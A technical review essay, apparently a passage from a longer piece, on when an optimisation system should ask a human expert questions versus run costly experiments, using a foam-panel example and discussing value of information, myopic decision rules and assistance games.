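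Feedback in ordinary language is another way around this problem. Kobalczyk and colleagues' system also models utility as a function of the settings, but its language model can apply the expert's earlier messages to new results. The foam engineer's remark about panels that are too heavy to lift can help it label panels made a month later. The system also asks about her general goals before the first experiment, when she has no results to compare.

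A single session could have practical benefits that the simulations didn't measure. Lin and colleagues kept the batch sizes the same to make the comparison fair. But if the laboratory no longer has to wait for the engineer, it can make panels in smaller batches, or one at a time, and use each result to choose the next recipe.

Separating the two kinds of learning completely is riskier. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the loop to search for scenarios that test whether an autonomous system behaves ethically, with a language model in place of the human expert. On a power-grid problem, it compared two versions that switched from one rule for choosing tests to another halfway through the search. One rule favoured scenarios that the expert seemed likely to prefer, and the other concentrated on the measured outcomes. Both versions did worse than one that pursued the two aims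 together throughout, and the results depended heavily on when the switch happened. A version that refitted both models after every update progressed much like the paper's own method, which scores the two kinds of information together, but ended slightly lower. With only five runs per method, this is modest evidence for updating both models as the search goes on.

### When early questions can mislead

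The simulations suited early questioning because the first batch gave the system a fairly good picture of what was possible, and the simulated experts knew what they wanted from the start.

Suppose instead that the foam team's first panels all come out below 25 N/mm, and the outcome model wrongly predicts that no recipe can do much better. Every question in the session will then be about soft panels. A linear utility model fitted to the engineer's answers correctly estimates that, in this range, she would accept an extra 100 grams for 2 N/mm of stiffness. A later batch shows that stiffer panels are possible. At the same exchange rate, panel C (40 N/mm, 1.4 kg) scores 12 and panel B (30 N/mm, 1.2 kg) scores 6, so the system directs its remaining experiments towards panels like C. The engineer actually prefers B, because 30 N/mm is stiff enough. One more question after the later batch would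 have revealed this, but the session had already ended.

A Gaussian process would be less confident about panels so unlike those in the questions, and qNEIUU would allow for that uncertainty. But neither could learn whether the engineer prefers B or C without asking her. The risk is greatest when the first batch is small for the number of settings, when measurements are noisy, or when good designs occupy a narrow part of the range. The team can watch for it by checking whether new panels have outcomes unlike any the engineer has judged. If they do, the team should ask her about them before choosing another batch.

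Early questions can also fail if she forms her preferences by looking at results. She may not think about vibration until she sees the first very stiff panel, or she may accept more weight once she sees how little stiffness a light panel can have. The simulated experts used a fixed utility function, so these tests could not detect any benefit from letting an expert learn. The case for several sessions is probably stronger for a person new to the problem than the simulations suggest.

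### A single choice shortly before the end

At the other extreme, the team could search without the engineer for most of the project and consult her just before the budget runs out. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues, 2021) proposes this method. The usual Pareto approach lets the expert choose only after the last experiment. By then, her ideal design may lie between the ones the team has tested, and no experiments are left to try it.

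Ungredda and colleagues instead stop a standard Pareto search *p* experiments before the end. The surrogate models predict the whole front, including designs nobody has tested, and the expert picks the point she likes best. The system infers Chebyshev weights from her pick and uses them to choose the last *p* experiments. If the search then finds a design better than her pick in every respect, she doesn't have to choose again. Otherwise, she picks from the tested designs.

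Suppose the engineer picks a predicted panel that falls 2 points short of ideal on stiffness and 4 points short on lightness. The system gives stiffness a weight of two-thirds and lightness a weight of one-third, which makes both weighted shortfalls 1.33. It then looks for recipes that reduce the larger weighted shortfall. Picking one of 100 predicted panels provides up to 6.6 bits of information, while a comparison provides one bit.

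On all three test functions, consulting the expert one or two experiments before the end gave significantly better final designs than waiting until after the last experiment. Consulting early still helped, though apparently slightly less, when the simulated expert's true utility was linear but the system assumed a Chebyshev form.

The best time to ask depended on the budget. With 100 experiments, it was about 20 before the end. With 40, it was one before the end, because the predicted front was still too inaccurate to guide more than one experiment. All three functions had only two settings and two properties, so 80 experiments were enough to map them closely. The same number would map a recipe with ten settings much less accurately, so the foam team might do better to ask later. The method also relies on the expert seeing the whole front at once, which is easy on a two-dimensional chart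 but difficult with five properties.

Lin and colleagues' method uses the expert's answers differently, which may explain why early questioning succeeded in their tests despite these results. Ungredda and colleagues turn one pick into exact weights and never revise them. If the predicted front is wrong, the expert chooses among the wrong options, and every remaining experiment is based on that choice. Lin and colleagues collect many comparisons, each of which remains valid if the predictions change, and they allow for the remaining uncertainty.

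Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, compared asking questions at regular intervals with saving them for the end. These fixed schedules were benchmarks for their main proposal, an algorithm that sets its own schedule. The simulated expert answered without errors, and each question counted the same as an experiment toward a total budget of 30. When the system picked pairs at random, spreading the questions out was only slightly better than leaving them until the end. Choosing informative pairs made a larger difference.

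The number of questions needed also depended on the problem. When the two objectives nearly coincided, the Pareto front was narrow and about four questions were enough. With a wider front, the best design depended more on the expert's preferences. On the widest front, the search might have benefited from more than the 12 questions the researchers allowed.

If the foam engineer is willing to answer 75 questions over four batches of panels, the team could reasonably ask 45 after the first batch, when the answers can still influence all the later experiments. It could ask ten more after each of the next two batches, concentrating on outcomes unlike those she has already judged. The remaining ten questions would be enough to compare every pair among the five best panels at the end.

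## Deciding at each step whether to ask or to experiment

A plan that gives the foam engineer 45 questions after the first batch and ten at each later stage fixes the schedule before anyone knows how useful her answers will be. Fixed schedules are still common. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) asks the expert one question after every experiment. The alternative is to work out at each step whether a question or an experiment would improve the final choice more, given the resources each one uses.

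### One measure for questions and experiments

The value of information can rank experiments as well as questions. Let *G* be the expected utility of the design that the team would choose if it stopped now, averaged over everything it doesn't know about the outcomes and about the engineer's preferences. For a question or an experiment *a*, the value of information per unit of cost is

(E[*G* after *a*] − *G* now) / (cost of *a*).

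The system calculates this score for the best available question and the best available experiment. It carries out whichever scores higher, updates its models, and repeats the process. An answer changes the estimate of *g* and an experiment changes the estimate of *f*, but both are scored by their effect on the utility of the design the team ends up with, so the two scores are in the same unit.

Suppose the engineer has one of two goals, and the system assigns them equal probability. Under goal A she mainly wants stiffness, and under goal B she mainly wants low weight. The team has tested panels X and Y and could also make panel Z.

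| Panel | Utility under goal A | Utility under goal B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (tested) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Y (tested) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Z, if it works | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Z, if it fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Asking her to choose between X and Y costs 1 unit. If her answer is reliable, the team will end up with X under goal A and Y under goal B, for an expected utility of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is 0.25 above the current best of 0.60. Testing Z costs 5 units and has an even chance of success. A success would also raise the best expected utility to 0.85, and a failure would leave it at 0.60, so the test adds 0.125 on average. The question adds 0.25 per unit of cost and the test adds 0.025, so the team should ask first.

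Her answer changes what each experiment is worth. If she has goal A, testing Z is worth nothing, because even a successful Z is worse than X. If she has goal B, the test still has a 50% chance of adding 0.05, so it is worth 0.025.

An answer can also make an experiment more valuable. Panel W has a 40% chance of working, in which case it scores 1.0 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B. Otherwise it is useless. Before the engineer answers, a working W has an expected utility of 0.65, only 0.05 above X and Y, so the test is worth 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If she has goal A, the test is worth 0.04, and if she has goal B, it is worth nothing. Asking first lets the team skip the test, which costs 5 units, in the half of cases where she has goal B.

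### Dividing by the cost

Dividing each action's improvement by its cost favours the action that gives the most improvement per unit of a fixed budget. Haltia and colleagues chose this over subtracting the cost because subtraction can favour an expensive action with a poor return per unit spent. Suppose a question costs 1 unit and adds 0.02, an experiment costs 5 units and adds 0.07, and the team values a unit of cost at 0.005 in utility. Subtraction scores the experiment higher, at 0.045 against 0.015, but division scores the question higher, at 0.020 against 0.014. Five questions of that quality would add 0.10 for the same cost as the experiment, although later questions usually add less than earlier ones.

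Subtracting cost makes more sense if the team can stop at any time and spend the remaining money on something else. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) focuses on that case and subtracts the cost of the search from the quality of the result.

There is some evidence that dividing by cost works when people are involved. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) describes a system that divides each prototype's expected improvement by its estimated cost. In a user study, participants reached designs of comparable performance for about 67% of the cost of standard Bayesian optimization. However, the system only chose among prototypes of different costs, so the study did not test the choice between a prototype and a question.

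Choosing the option with the highest expected gain per unit can also go badly wrong. Suppose the best panel so far scores 0.60 and the team has 10 units left. It could make minor changes to the recipe, which each use 1 unit and have an even chance of reaching 0.62. Or it could try a new resin, which uses all 10 units and has an even chance of reaching 0.78. The expected gain per unit is 0.010 for a minor change and 0.009 for the resin, so the team makes a minor change. It then has too few units left to try the resin and can gain at most 0.02, whereas the resin would have gained 0.09 on average.

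Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that for any factor, however large, there is a problem in which the best plan gains more than that many times as much as expected improvement per unit of cost. Their proof, like the resin example, combines cheap experiments that have little uncertainty with expensive ones that have a lot.

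They also explain why the rule looks safer than it is. In the knapsack problem, where someone packs a bag with the most valuable items it can hold, a version of the same rule always achieves at least half the best possible total. But the values of items in a bag add up, whereas the gains from minor changes don't, because the team will use only one panel. If those gains did add up, ten minor changes would be worth 0.10 and would beat the resin. The theorem covers only experiments, but a long run of cheap questions could also use up the money for an expensive panel.

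### When one more answer seems worthless

The first example assumed that the engineer's answers are reliable. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If she picks X, the probability of goal A rises to 90%, and X has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If she picks Y, Y has an expected utility of 0.76. The average is 0.80, so the first question is now worth 0.20 instead of 0.25, which is still far more per unit than any of the tests.

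She picks X. The system could check by asking her again. If she repeats her choice, the team will still choose X. If she picks Y, the two answers cancel out, the probability of goal A returns to 50%, and X and Y tie at 0.60, so the team would have no reason to switch. Since neither answer could lead to a better choice than X, the value of asking again is exactly 0.

Two more answers could change the choice, though. There is a 9% chance that she picks Y both times. If she does, the probability of goal A would be 10%, and the expected utility would be 0.76 for Y and 0.36 for X. Switching to Y would gain 0.40, so the two questions together are worth 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036, or 0.018 per unit.

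Testing W has the same expected gain as asking the two questions. With goal A at 90%, a successful W has an expected utility of 0.93, so the test is worth 0.4 × (0.93 − 0.84) = 0.036. But the test uses 5 units instead of 2, so it gains only 0.0072 per unit. A system that looks one step ahead still tests W, because it values the question at 0.

The questions are worth more per unit than this suggests, because the team doesn't always have to ask both. There is an 82% chance that the engineer picks X again, in which case the second question can't change anything and the system can skip it. This lowers the average number of units used to 1.18 and raises the value per unit to about 0.031.

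How much the team loses by this mistake depends on the remaining budget. With 5 units left, four more questions would add 0.046, while testing W adds 0.036, so the loss is small. With 2 units left, the team doesn't have enough budget to test W. Under the one-step rule, no action would seem worth taking, and the team would give up the whole 0.036. This is especially risky if the team also uses the rule to decide when to stop asking, as *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests it could.

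Researchers call this kind of calculation *myopic*. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) points out that finding the best next test requires considering every possible sequence of tests, which is rarely practical. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five, before counting the different results each action could have. Planning over many steps is possible with approximations, but it takes far more computation.

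### Valuing several answers together

When each test provides only weak evidence, the value of repeating it often follows an S-shaped curve. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes this curve, in which the first few tests are worth almost nothing, the next few are worth much more, and then the gains level off. According to the tutorial, this pattern is almost certain when a test has only two possible results, as when judging a baseball player after one turn at bat. A comparison also has only two possible results, so the same concern applies directly when asking an expert to make one.

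The tutorial's remedy is simple. For each possible action, the system calculates the value of repeating it *k* times, divides by *k*, and uses the highest average it finds. It then carries out the action once and recalculates. After the engineer's first choice of X, the figures are:

| Further questions | Total value | Value per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
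| 4 | 0.046 | 0.011 |

The best average for asking is 0.018, higher than the 0.0072 for testing W, so the system asks again. If she picks X a second time, the probability of goal A rises to 99%. It would then take three contrary answers in a row to change the team's mind, so the best average for asking falls to 0.0013. Testing W is then worth 0.0079 per unit, so the system runs the experiment. If she picks Y instead, the goals are equally likely again and the next question is worth 0.20.

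Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, developed the same idea after encountering the problem while tuning industrial imaging machines. Their one-step rule almost never measured highly uncertain options, even those likely to prove best after enough measurements. They tested a rule that estimates the combined value of any number of repeated measurements of one option. In simulations with two options and up to five measurements, it reduced regret by as much as 0.30, where the largest possible difference was 0.5. When measurements carried a small penalty and were fairly accurate, the improvement was only about 0.01, because a single measurement was informative enough for the one-step rule to work.

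The S-shaped curve also affects how the team should spread its questions. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that, with many identical options and a limited budget, ignoring some options is often better than measuring all of them equally. If the engineer can answer only ten more questions about twenty similar panels, asking all ten about a few panels may be more useful than pairing up the panels and asking once about each pair.

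Asking the same question twice is also not ideal in practice, since she may remember what she said. A better second question would use a different pair that separates the same two goals, preferably one where a surprising answer would be hard to explain as a mistake. Suppose an engineer with goal A would wrongly choose the lighter panel only 2% of the time, because the stiffer one suits her much better, while an engineer with goal B would choose it 90% of the time. If she chose the lighter panel, the probability of goal A would fall from 90% to 17%, and the team would switch to Y straight away. That question is worth 0.036, as much as two repeats of the original.

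In economics, Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this result depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that under a natural measure even a small amount has some value, provided it comes in a form that suits the decision. For the foam team, this means looking for a better question before concluding that more questions are useless.

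### Tests of the rule in simulation

Ungredda and Branke built the first algorithm in this line of work that chooses between questions and experiments by value per unit of cost. The algorithm predicts the two properties of each design with two surrogate models and represents the expert's preferences as many possible sets of Chebyshev weights. After each answer, it discards every set that contradicts the answer. To value an experiment, it simulates possible results and finds the best design after each one. It only asks the expert to compare pairs of tested designs on the Pareto front, because a predicted outcome might be unattainable.

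The researchers tested the algorithm against the fixed schedules described earlier, with the same budget of 30. They used three versions of a simple problem with two settings and two properties, and averaged the results over 200 runs. The algorithm asked more questions on the versions with a wider Pareto front.

Deciding at each step generally did as well as or better than the fixed schedules, even when the researchers gave each schedule its best number of questions. But a schedule that asked at regular intervals, using the same rule to choose pairs, did about equally well when it had the right number of questions. The main benefit of deciding at each step is therefore that a team doesn't have to set this number beforehand, when in practice it could not know the right one.

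These tests leave out two difficulties. Questions and experiments cost the same, so dividing by cost never changed a decision. The experts also never made mistakes, so the system never had to decide whether to check a doubtful answer.

Haltia and colleagues tested the same rule with unequal costs and noisy answers. On a test function with six settings, where an experiment cost five times as much as a comparison, the system spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter. Comparisons gave rapid early progress, but their yes-or-no answers could not locate the best design precisely, so the system switched mainly to experiments. The exact shares of the budget may not apply to learning preferences, because the comparisons in this study are forecasts of test results under a known utility function.

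The price of an experiment relative to a comparison also mattered:

| Price of an experiment, in comparisons | Share of budget spent on comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 41% |

Even when comparisons were very cheap, the system spent most of its budget on experiments. The 41% it spent on comparisons bought about 14 of them for every experiment.

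The study also found a case where looking one step ahead leads to too many questions. The final result got worse at moderate comparison noise, then recovered as the noise increased further. Haltia and colleagues explain that moderately noisy answers still looked worth asking for in the middle of the search, although they did little good. When the answers were noisier still, the system stopped asking sooner and spent the money on experiments. A one-step rule can therefore overvalue questions as well as undervalue them, so adding a bonus for asking would not reliably correct it.

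### A choice between three actions

QUIVER, which Burnat published in May 2026, adds a third action, asking for an indifference adjustment. At each step, the system chooses among the three actions. An experiment uses 5 units of the budget, a comparison uses 1, and an indifference adjustment uses 1.15. The total budget is 500 units, enough for 100 experiments if the system asks no questions. The system searches for designs with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs found so far.

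On the hardest of four test problems, which had 26 settings and three properties, QUIVER finished with an average regret of 2.82, which Burnat describes as a 25% improvement over the 3.77 of a version that only ran experiments. Two versions that each combined experiments with only one kind of question both finished at 3.90.

The evidence for that improvement is weak. Burnat ran each method only five times, and QUIVER's regret had a standard deviation of 1.4. If the runs were independent, the gap of 0.95 between QUIVER and the experiments-only version has a standard error of about 0.75, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on the second-hardest problem, where QUIVER's regret was 2.14 against 2.43 for experiments alone, a gap of more than three standard errors. The versions with one kind of question both finished at 2.24 on that problem, only about one standard error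 behind QUIVER.

The choice of baselines also makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. The versions with one kind of question asked between 347 and 400 questions, which left enough money for only about 20 experiments, while QUIVER asked 36 questions and ran about 92 experiments. QUIVER also chose pairs on which its possible sets of weights disagreed, while the other versions picked pairs at random. Given how much the choice of pairs mattered in Ungredda and Branke's tests, this could explain part of the difference. A fairer baseline would ask 36 well-chosen questions at regular intervals. Burnat describes a version with a fixed schedule and another that picks actions at random, but the table of main results includes neither.

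The paper's results only partly support its claim that QUIVER adapts to the problem. Adjustments rose from 13% of the questions on one of the easy problems to 35% on the hardest. But QUIVER averaged 36 questions on each of the four problems, and the division of its budget between questions and experiments hardly changed.

### Comparing bits with utility

A likely source of trouble is that QUIVER values questions and experiments in different units. It estimates the rise in expected utility from an experiment, but the fall in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the system is about the expert's weights, from a question. It then divides each estimate by the cost of that experiment or question and picks the option with the largest result.

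There is no fixed conversion between the two figures, although Burnat argues that both stand for the same goal of reducing regret. Multiplying all utilities by ten would make every experiment look ten times as valuable and leave the score of every question unchanged. Measuring entropy in bits instead of natural units would raise the score of every question by 44% and leave the values of the experiments unchanged. Either change could alter what the system does next, even though the expert's preferences stay the same.

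Entropy avoids one flaw of the one-step rule, which can assign no value to an informative question. After the foam engineer has picked X once, asking her again is worth 0 in expected utility but would still provide 0.21 bits of information about her goal. However, entropy also counts information from answers that could not change the team's choice, which is why BALD picked pair R earlier.

The test of fatigue shows how odd the results can become. Burnat made each adjustment more expensive than the last, to represent a tiring expert. The cost of the next adjustment was

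1.15 × (1 + *α* × number of adjustments so far),

where a larger *α* means faster fatigue. As *α* rose from 0 to 0.15, the average number of questions fell from 159 to 70, the share of adjustments fell from 62% to 55%, and regret rose from 0 to 0.14. The system did respond to the rising cost, but not by much. At the highest setting it made 38 adjustments on average, and by that point one adjustment cost about 7.5 units. It was paying more for an adjustment than for an experiment, and over seven times as much as for a comparison.

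The figures for no fatigue also disagree with the main results, even though both come from the same three-property problem with the same stated costs. The main table reports about 29 comparisons and 7 adjustments, so adjustments make up 20% of the total. The fatigue table reports 60 and 99, which raises the share to 62%. The paper does not explain the difference, so neither share is a safe guide to how often a team should ask for adjustments.

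All the experts in these tests were simulated and had linear utility functions, which is the form QUIVER assumes. The foam engineer's preferences change slope near 30 N/mm, so even a perfectly tuned version of QUIVER would fit a function of the wrong shape.

### How informative is a close choice?

QUIVER's theoretical case for adjustments relies partly on a formula for *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an answer can determine an unknown quantity. Let *w* be the list of the expert's weights and *d* the list of differences between two options, one for each property. The utility difference is then *w*ᵀ*d*. If *p* is the probability that she picks the first option and *σ* is the noise in her choices, Burnat gives the information in a comparison as

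(*w*ᵀ*d*)² *p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*².

This is zero when she is indifferent, because *w*ᵀ*d* is then zero. Burnat concludes that a comparison gives almost no information when the expert finds the two options nearly equal.

The standard result for the logistic model is different. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to choose comparisons for training models that score the answers of AI systems. With the same noise term added, it is

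*dd*ᵀ *p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*².

The table *dd*ᵀ depends only on how the options differ, so it doesn't shrink when the expert is indifferent. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50%, so for a given difference in properties, a close choice is the most informative.

A small example shows how much the formulas differ. One panel is 1 point better than another on stiffness and 1 point worse on lightness. The weights are *w* on stiffness and 1 − *w* on lightness, and *σ* is 0.15, as in Burnat's simulations. The utility difference is 2*w* − 1, which changes by 2 for each unit of *w*, so the standard information about *w* is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/0.0225.

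| True weight on stiffness | Chance of choosing the stiffer panel | Standard formula | Burnat's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 44 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 97% | 5.9 | 0.37 |

A comparison shows whether the engineer's exchange rate is above or below the one being tested, so it is most useful when the two rates are close. Burnat's formula measures information about the overall size of the weights, which is already fixed because the system requires them to add up to 1. The paper's formula for adjustments has a similar fault, because it measures information about the amount she reports rather than about the weights, which that amount reveals only indirectly.

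The error doesn't affect the regret figures, because QUIVER estimates the information from each question by simulation instead of using the formula. But it undermines the paper's explanation of why adjustments are better. Adjustments may still provide more information than comparisons, but not because close comparisons are uninformative.

When a choice is close because the two panels have almost the same stiffness and weight, *d* is tiny and the answer provides little information under the standard formula too. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs that differ greatly in their properties but that the model predicts will be nearly equal in value. For the foam engineer, such a pair would often be a very stiff, heavy panel and a fairly soft, light one.

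### Setting the price of an answer

The rule also requires the costs of questions and experiments to be in the same unit. Money alone is a poor choice because the engineer would lose patience long before the money ran out. If her time costs $120 an hour, a half-minute answer costs $1, while a panel costs $1,000. Suppose the best available panel would add 0.05 to expected utility. Any question that adds more than 0.00005 then scores better than that panel, so the system could ask hundreds of nearly useless questions before making another panel.

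If she is willing to give 75 answers and the laboratory can make 40 panels, the team has two separate budgets. It can't turn unused answers into more panels, so it should aim to use both well. One way is to give each question a penalty that reflects how scarce answers are. The team raises the penalty if she is on course to run out of answers well before the last panel, so that the system saves questions for decisions where they matter more, and lowers it if she is likely to have plenty left over.

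The decision to ask also depends on how much the question delays the experiments. Asking while the oven is busy causes no delay, but holding up the next batch for an answer may take a day of laboratory time. The foam team could therefore ask the most useful questions while each batch is being made. When the results arrive, the team could compare starting the next batch immediately with asking five more questions first. Valuing the five questions as a block also lets the system account for cases where several answers together could change its choice of panel, even if no single answer could.

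## Asking as part of an assistance game

Choosing between asking a question and running an experiment is one case of a more general problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people actually have. Researchers describe this problem as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act together, only the person knows the goal, and both receive rewards according to it.

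### The game and the design loop

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game formally. At each step, both players see the state *s*. The person takes an action *a*ᴴ, the machine takes an action *a*ᴿ, and both receive the reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*). The goal parameter *θ* determines which results are good. The person knows *θ*, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its values. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

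The foam project fits this description fairly well.

| Part of the game | In the foam project |
|---|---|
| State | The panels tested so far and the budget left |
| Machine's actions | Ask a question, make a panel or recommend one |
| Person's actions | Answer, or choose a panel |
| Goal parameter *θ* | The engineer's utility function *g* |
| Machine's belief | The probabilities it assigns to possible utility functions |
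| Reward | The utility of the final panel, minus the cost of questions and tests |

Questions and experiments are both actions, so the best policy also determines their order. The system needs no separate reward for learning, because a useful answer leads to a better panel. The main mismatch is that both players in the basic game know how actions change the world, but neither the engineer nor the system knows how an untested recipe will turn out. This makes the outcome function *f* a second hidden quantity, in addition to the engineer's preferences.

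Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best policies need only the current state and the machine's current belief about *θ*. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a single decision-maker plans without seeing the whole state. In the foam system, once the models include the past answers, their order doesn't matter.

### Learning first or learning along the way

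*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine colleagues, argues that a single policy that both learns the goal and acts can do better than learning the goal first and then optimising for it. Shah explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know if she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system that has to learn the goal before acting can't follow this plan, because it can't ask questions once it has started work.

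The foam team could do the same if the engineer were away until Thursday and both panels she might want had the same core. The laboratory could start curing the core on Tuesday and ask her about the surface layer when she returned.

A single policy can also postpone a question until the answer matters. Rohin Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn everything about its owner's goals at the start. It asks when she likes dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would hide if Martians landed. All these answers are part of her goal, but most will never affect what the robot does. Suppose the foam system has ten possible questions, each with a penalty of 1 unit for asking and a 20% chance of becoming relevant. Asking them all at the start incurs a penalty of 10 units, while asking each one only if it becomes relevant incurs 2 on average.

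The best combined policy is at least as good as the best learn-first policy, because asking everything at the start is one of its options. This guarantee applies only to ideal policies and doesn't show how large the benefit is. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, asking all 75 questions after the first batch gave about the same results as spreading them over three sessions. Flexible timing should matter more when the expert is often unavailable or when many questions may turn out to be irrelevant.

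Alternating between learning and acting at fixed intervals doesn't give the full benefit either. In Rohin Shah's example, a system spends ten steps learning and then ten acting, with no communication between the two parts. The learning part still can't choose its questions based on which answers will affect the next actions. Lin and colleagues' loop also follows a fixed timetable, but it avoids much of this problem because it asks about outcomes that the team could plausibly produce.

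### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, had already described preference questions in this way. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question or make a final decision, which ends the process. If *P* is its current belief, the value of the best policy is

*V*(*P*) = max{best expected utility of deciding now, max over *q* of [−*c*(*q*) + *γ* × (sum over *r* of Pr(*r*) × *V*(*P*ᵣ))]}.

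Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of question *q*, *P*ᵣ is the belief after answer *r*, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Because *V* appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that might follow it.

Boutilier gives an example in which a system that looks only one step ahead misses worthwhile questions. Six outcomes form a ring, and the person likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. A safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes, and the decision that matches the preferred pair has an expected utility of 0.95. A single answer can at best narrow the possibilities to two pairs, which raises the expected utility of the best risky decision to only 0.725. The system therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option. With reliable answers, two or three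 questions would identify the right pair. Asking them would reduce utility by about 0.05 in total, but knowing the pair would raise it by 0.20.

Calculating *V* exactly is impractical because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and an enormous number of possible beliefs about them. In Boutilier's method, each answer can double the number of pieces needed to describe the belief, so 20 answers could produce over a million. He therefore approximated *V* in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took over three hours on a computer of the time, after which the system could choose each action in a few hundredths of a second. However, approximation errors sometimes made it ask pointless questions or get stuck in a loop. The foam problem is harder still because the system doesn't know what each decision would lead to, whereas Boutilier assumed that it did.

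Approximate methods can now handle much larger games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the plans, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

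In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Standard reinforcement learning, which had to learn prediction and action together from the rewards, produced assistants that built at most 7%. Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

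The Minecraft assistant could only move, place or break blocks, so the study didn't test whether it would ask good questions. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, when a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a chatbot trained the same way would have a reason to ask for clarification, but they leave that to future work.

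*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Its measure of success is *assistance regret*, the gap between the total utility the pair achieved and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have achieved.

### Advice that the designer can refuse

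An assistant can also learn from how a designer responds to its suggestions. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) developed an assistant that suggests a design change at each step and leaves the decision to the designer. The assistant starts without knowing the designer's goal or biases, and infers both from the designer's actions.

In their model, the designer first thinks of a change, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion. The probability that the designer switches to the suggestion follows the logistic model of choice, where *β* again measures the designer's consistency, so refusing a suggestion is similar to answering a comparison.

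Suppose the assistant suggests a stiffer, heavier foam panel that is better than the engineer's own idea by 2 if she mainly wants stiffness and worse by 2 if she mainly wants low weight. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and *β* = 1, a refusal raises the probability that she mainly wants low weight to 88%.

But some designers resist any large change. If there is a 50% chance that the engineer would refuse the suggestion regardless of her goal, the same refusal raises the probability of low weight to only 63%. It also raises the probability that she resists large changes from 50% to 67%, so it would be sensible to suggest a smaller change next.

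De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on simulated designers planning a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half the designers refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 interactions, designers who received advice had significantly better trips than those using any alternative, including a system that asked comparison questions first and then planned the trip itself. A version that could also change the plan directly was ahead after eight interactions. Assistants that assumed every designer had this bias, or that none did, performed worse than one that inferred whether each designer had it.

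They also simulated managers who had to decide how much of three products to make. The average total reward over 20 runs was:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant watches first, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Assistant acts, but can hand back control to learn more | 163.1 |
| Assistant gives advice | 185.5 |
| Automation with the true goal | 187.6 |

The two automated assistants that had to learn the goal are a useful test of Rohin Shah's argument. The one that could learn along the way did no better than the one that learned first, although the approximate planning may not have found the best policy. Designers could ignore bad suggestions that an automated system would have acted on, and De Peuter and Kaski think this is largely why advice did well.

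However, advice takes more of the person's time. When the manager could spend only a little effort, automation worked better than advice, even if it relied only on the system's initial assumptions. The simulated people also behaved according to the assistant's model of them, so the results don't show how well the assistant would interpret a real engineer's refusals.

### When uncertainty is a reason to ask

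In an assistance game, uncertainty about the goal gives a machine a reason to ask for guidance only if the answer could change what it does and the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. In the ambulance problem, the answer could hardly change what the machine does.

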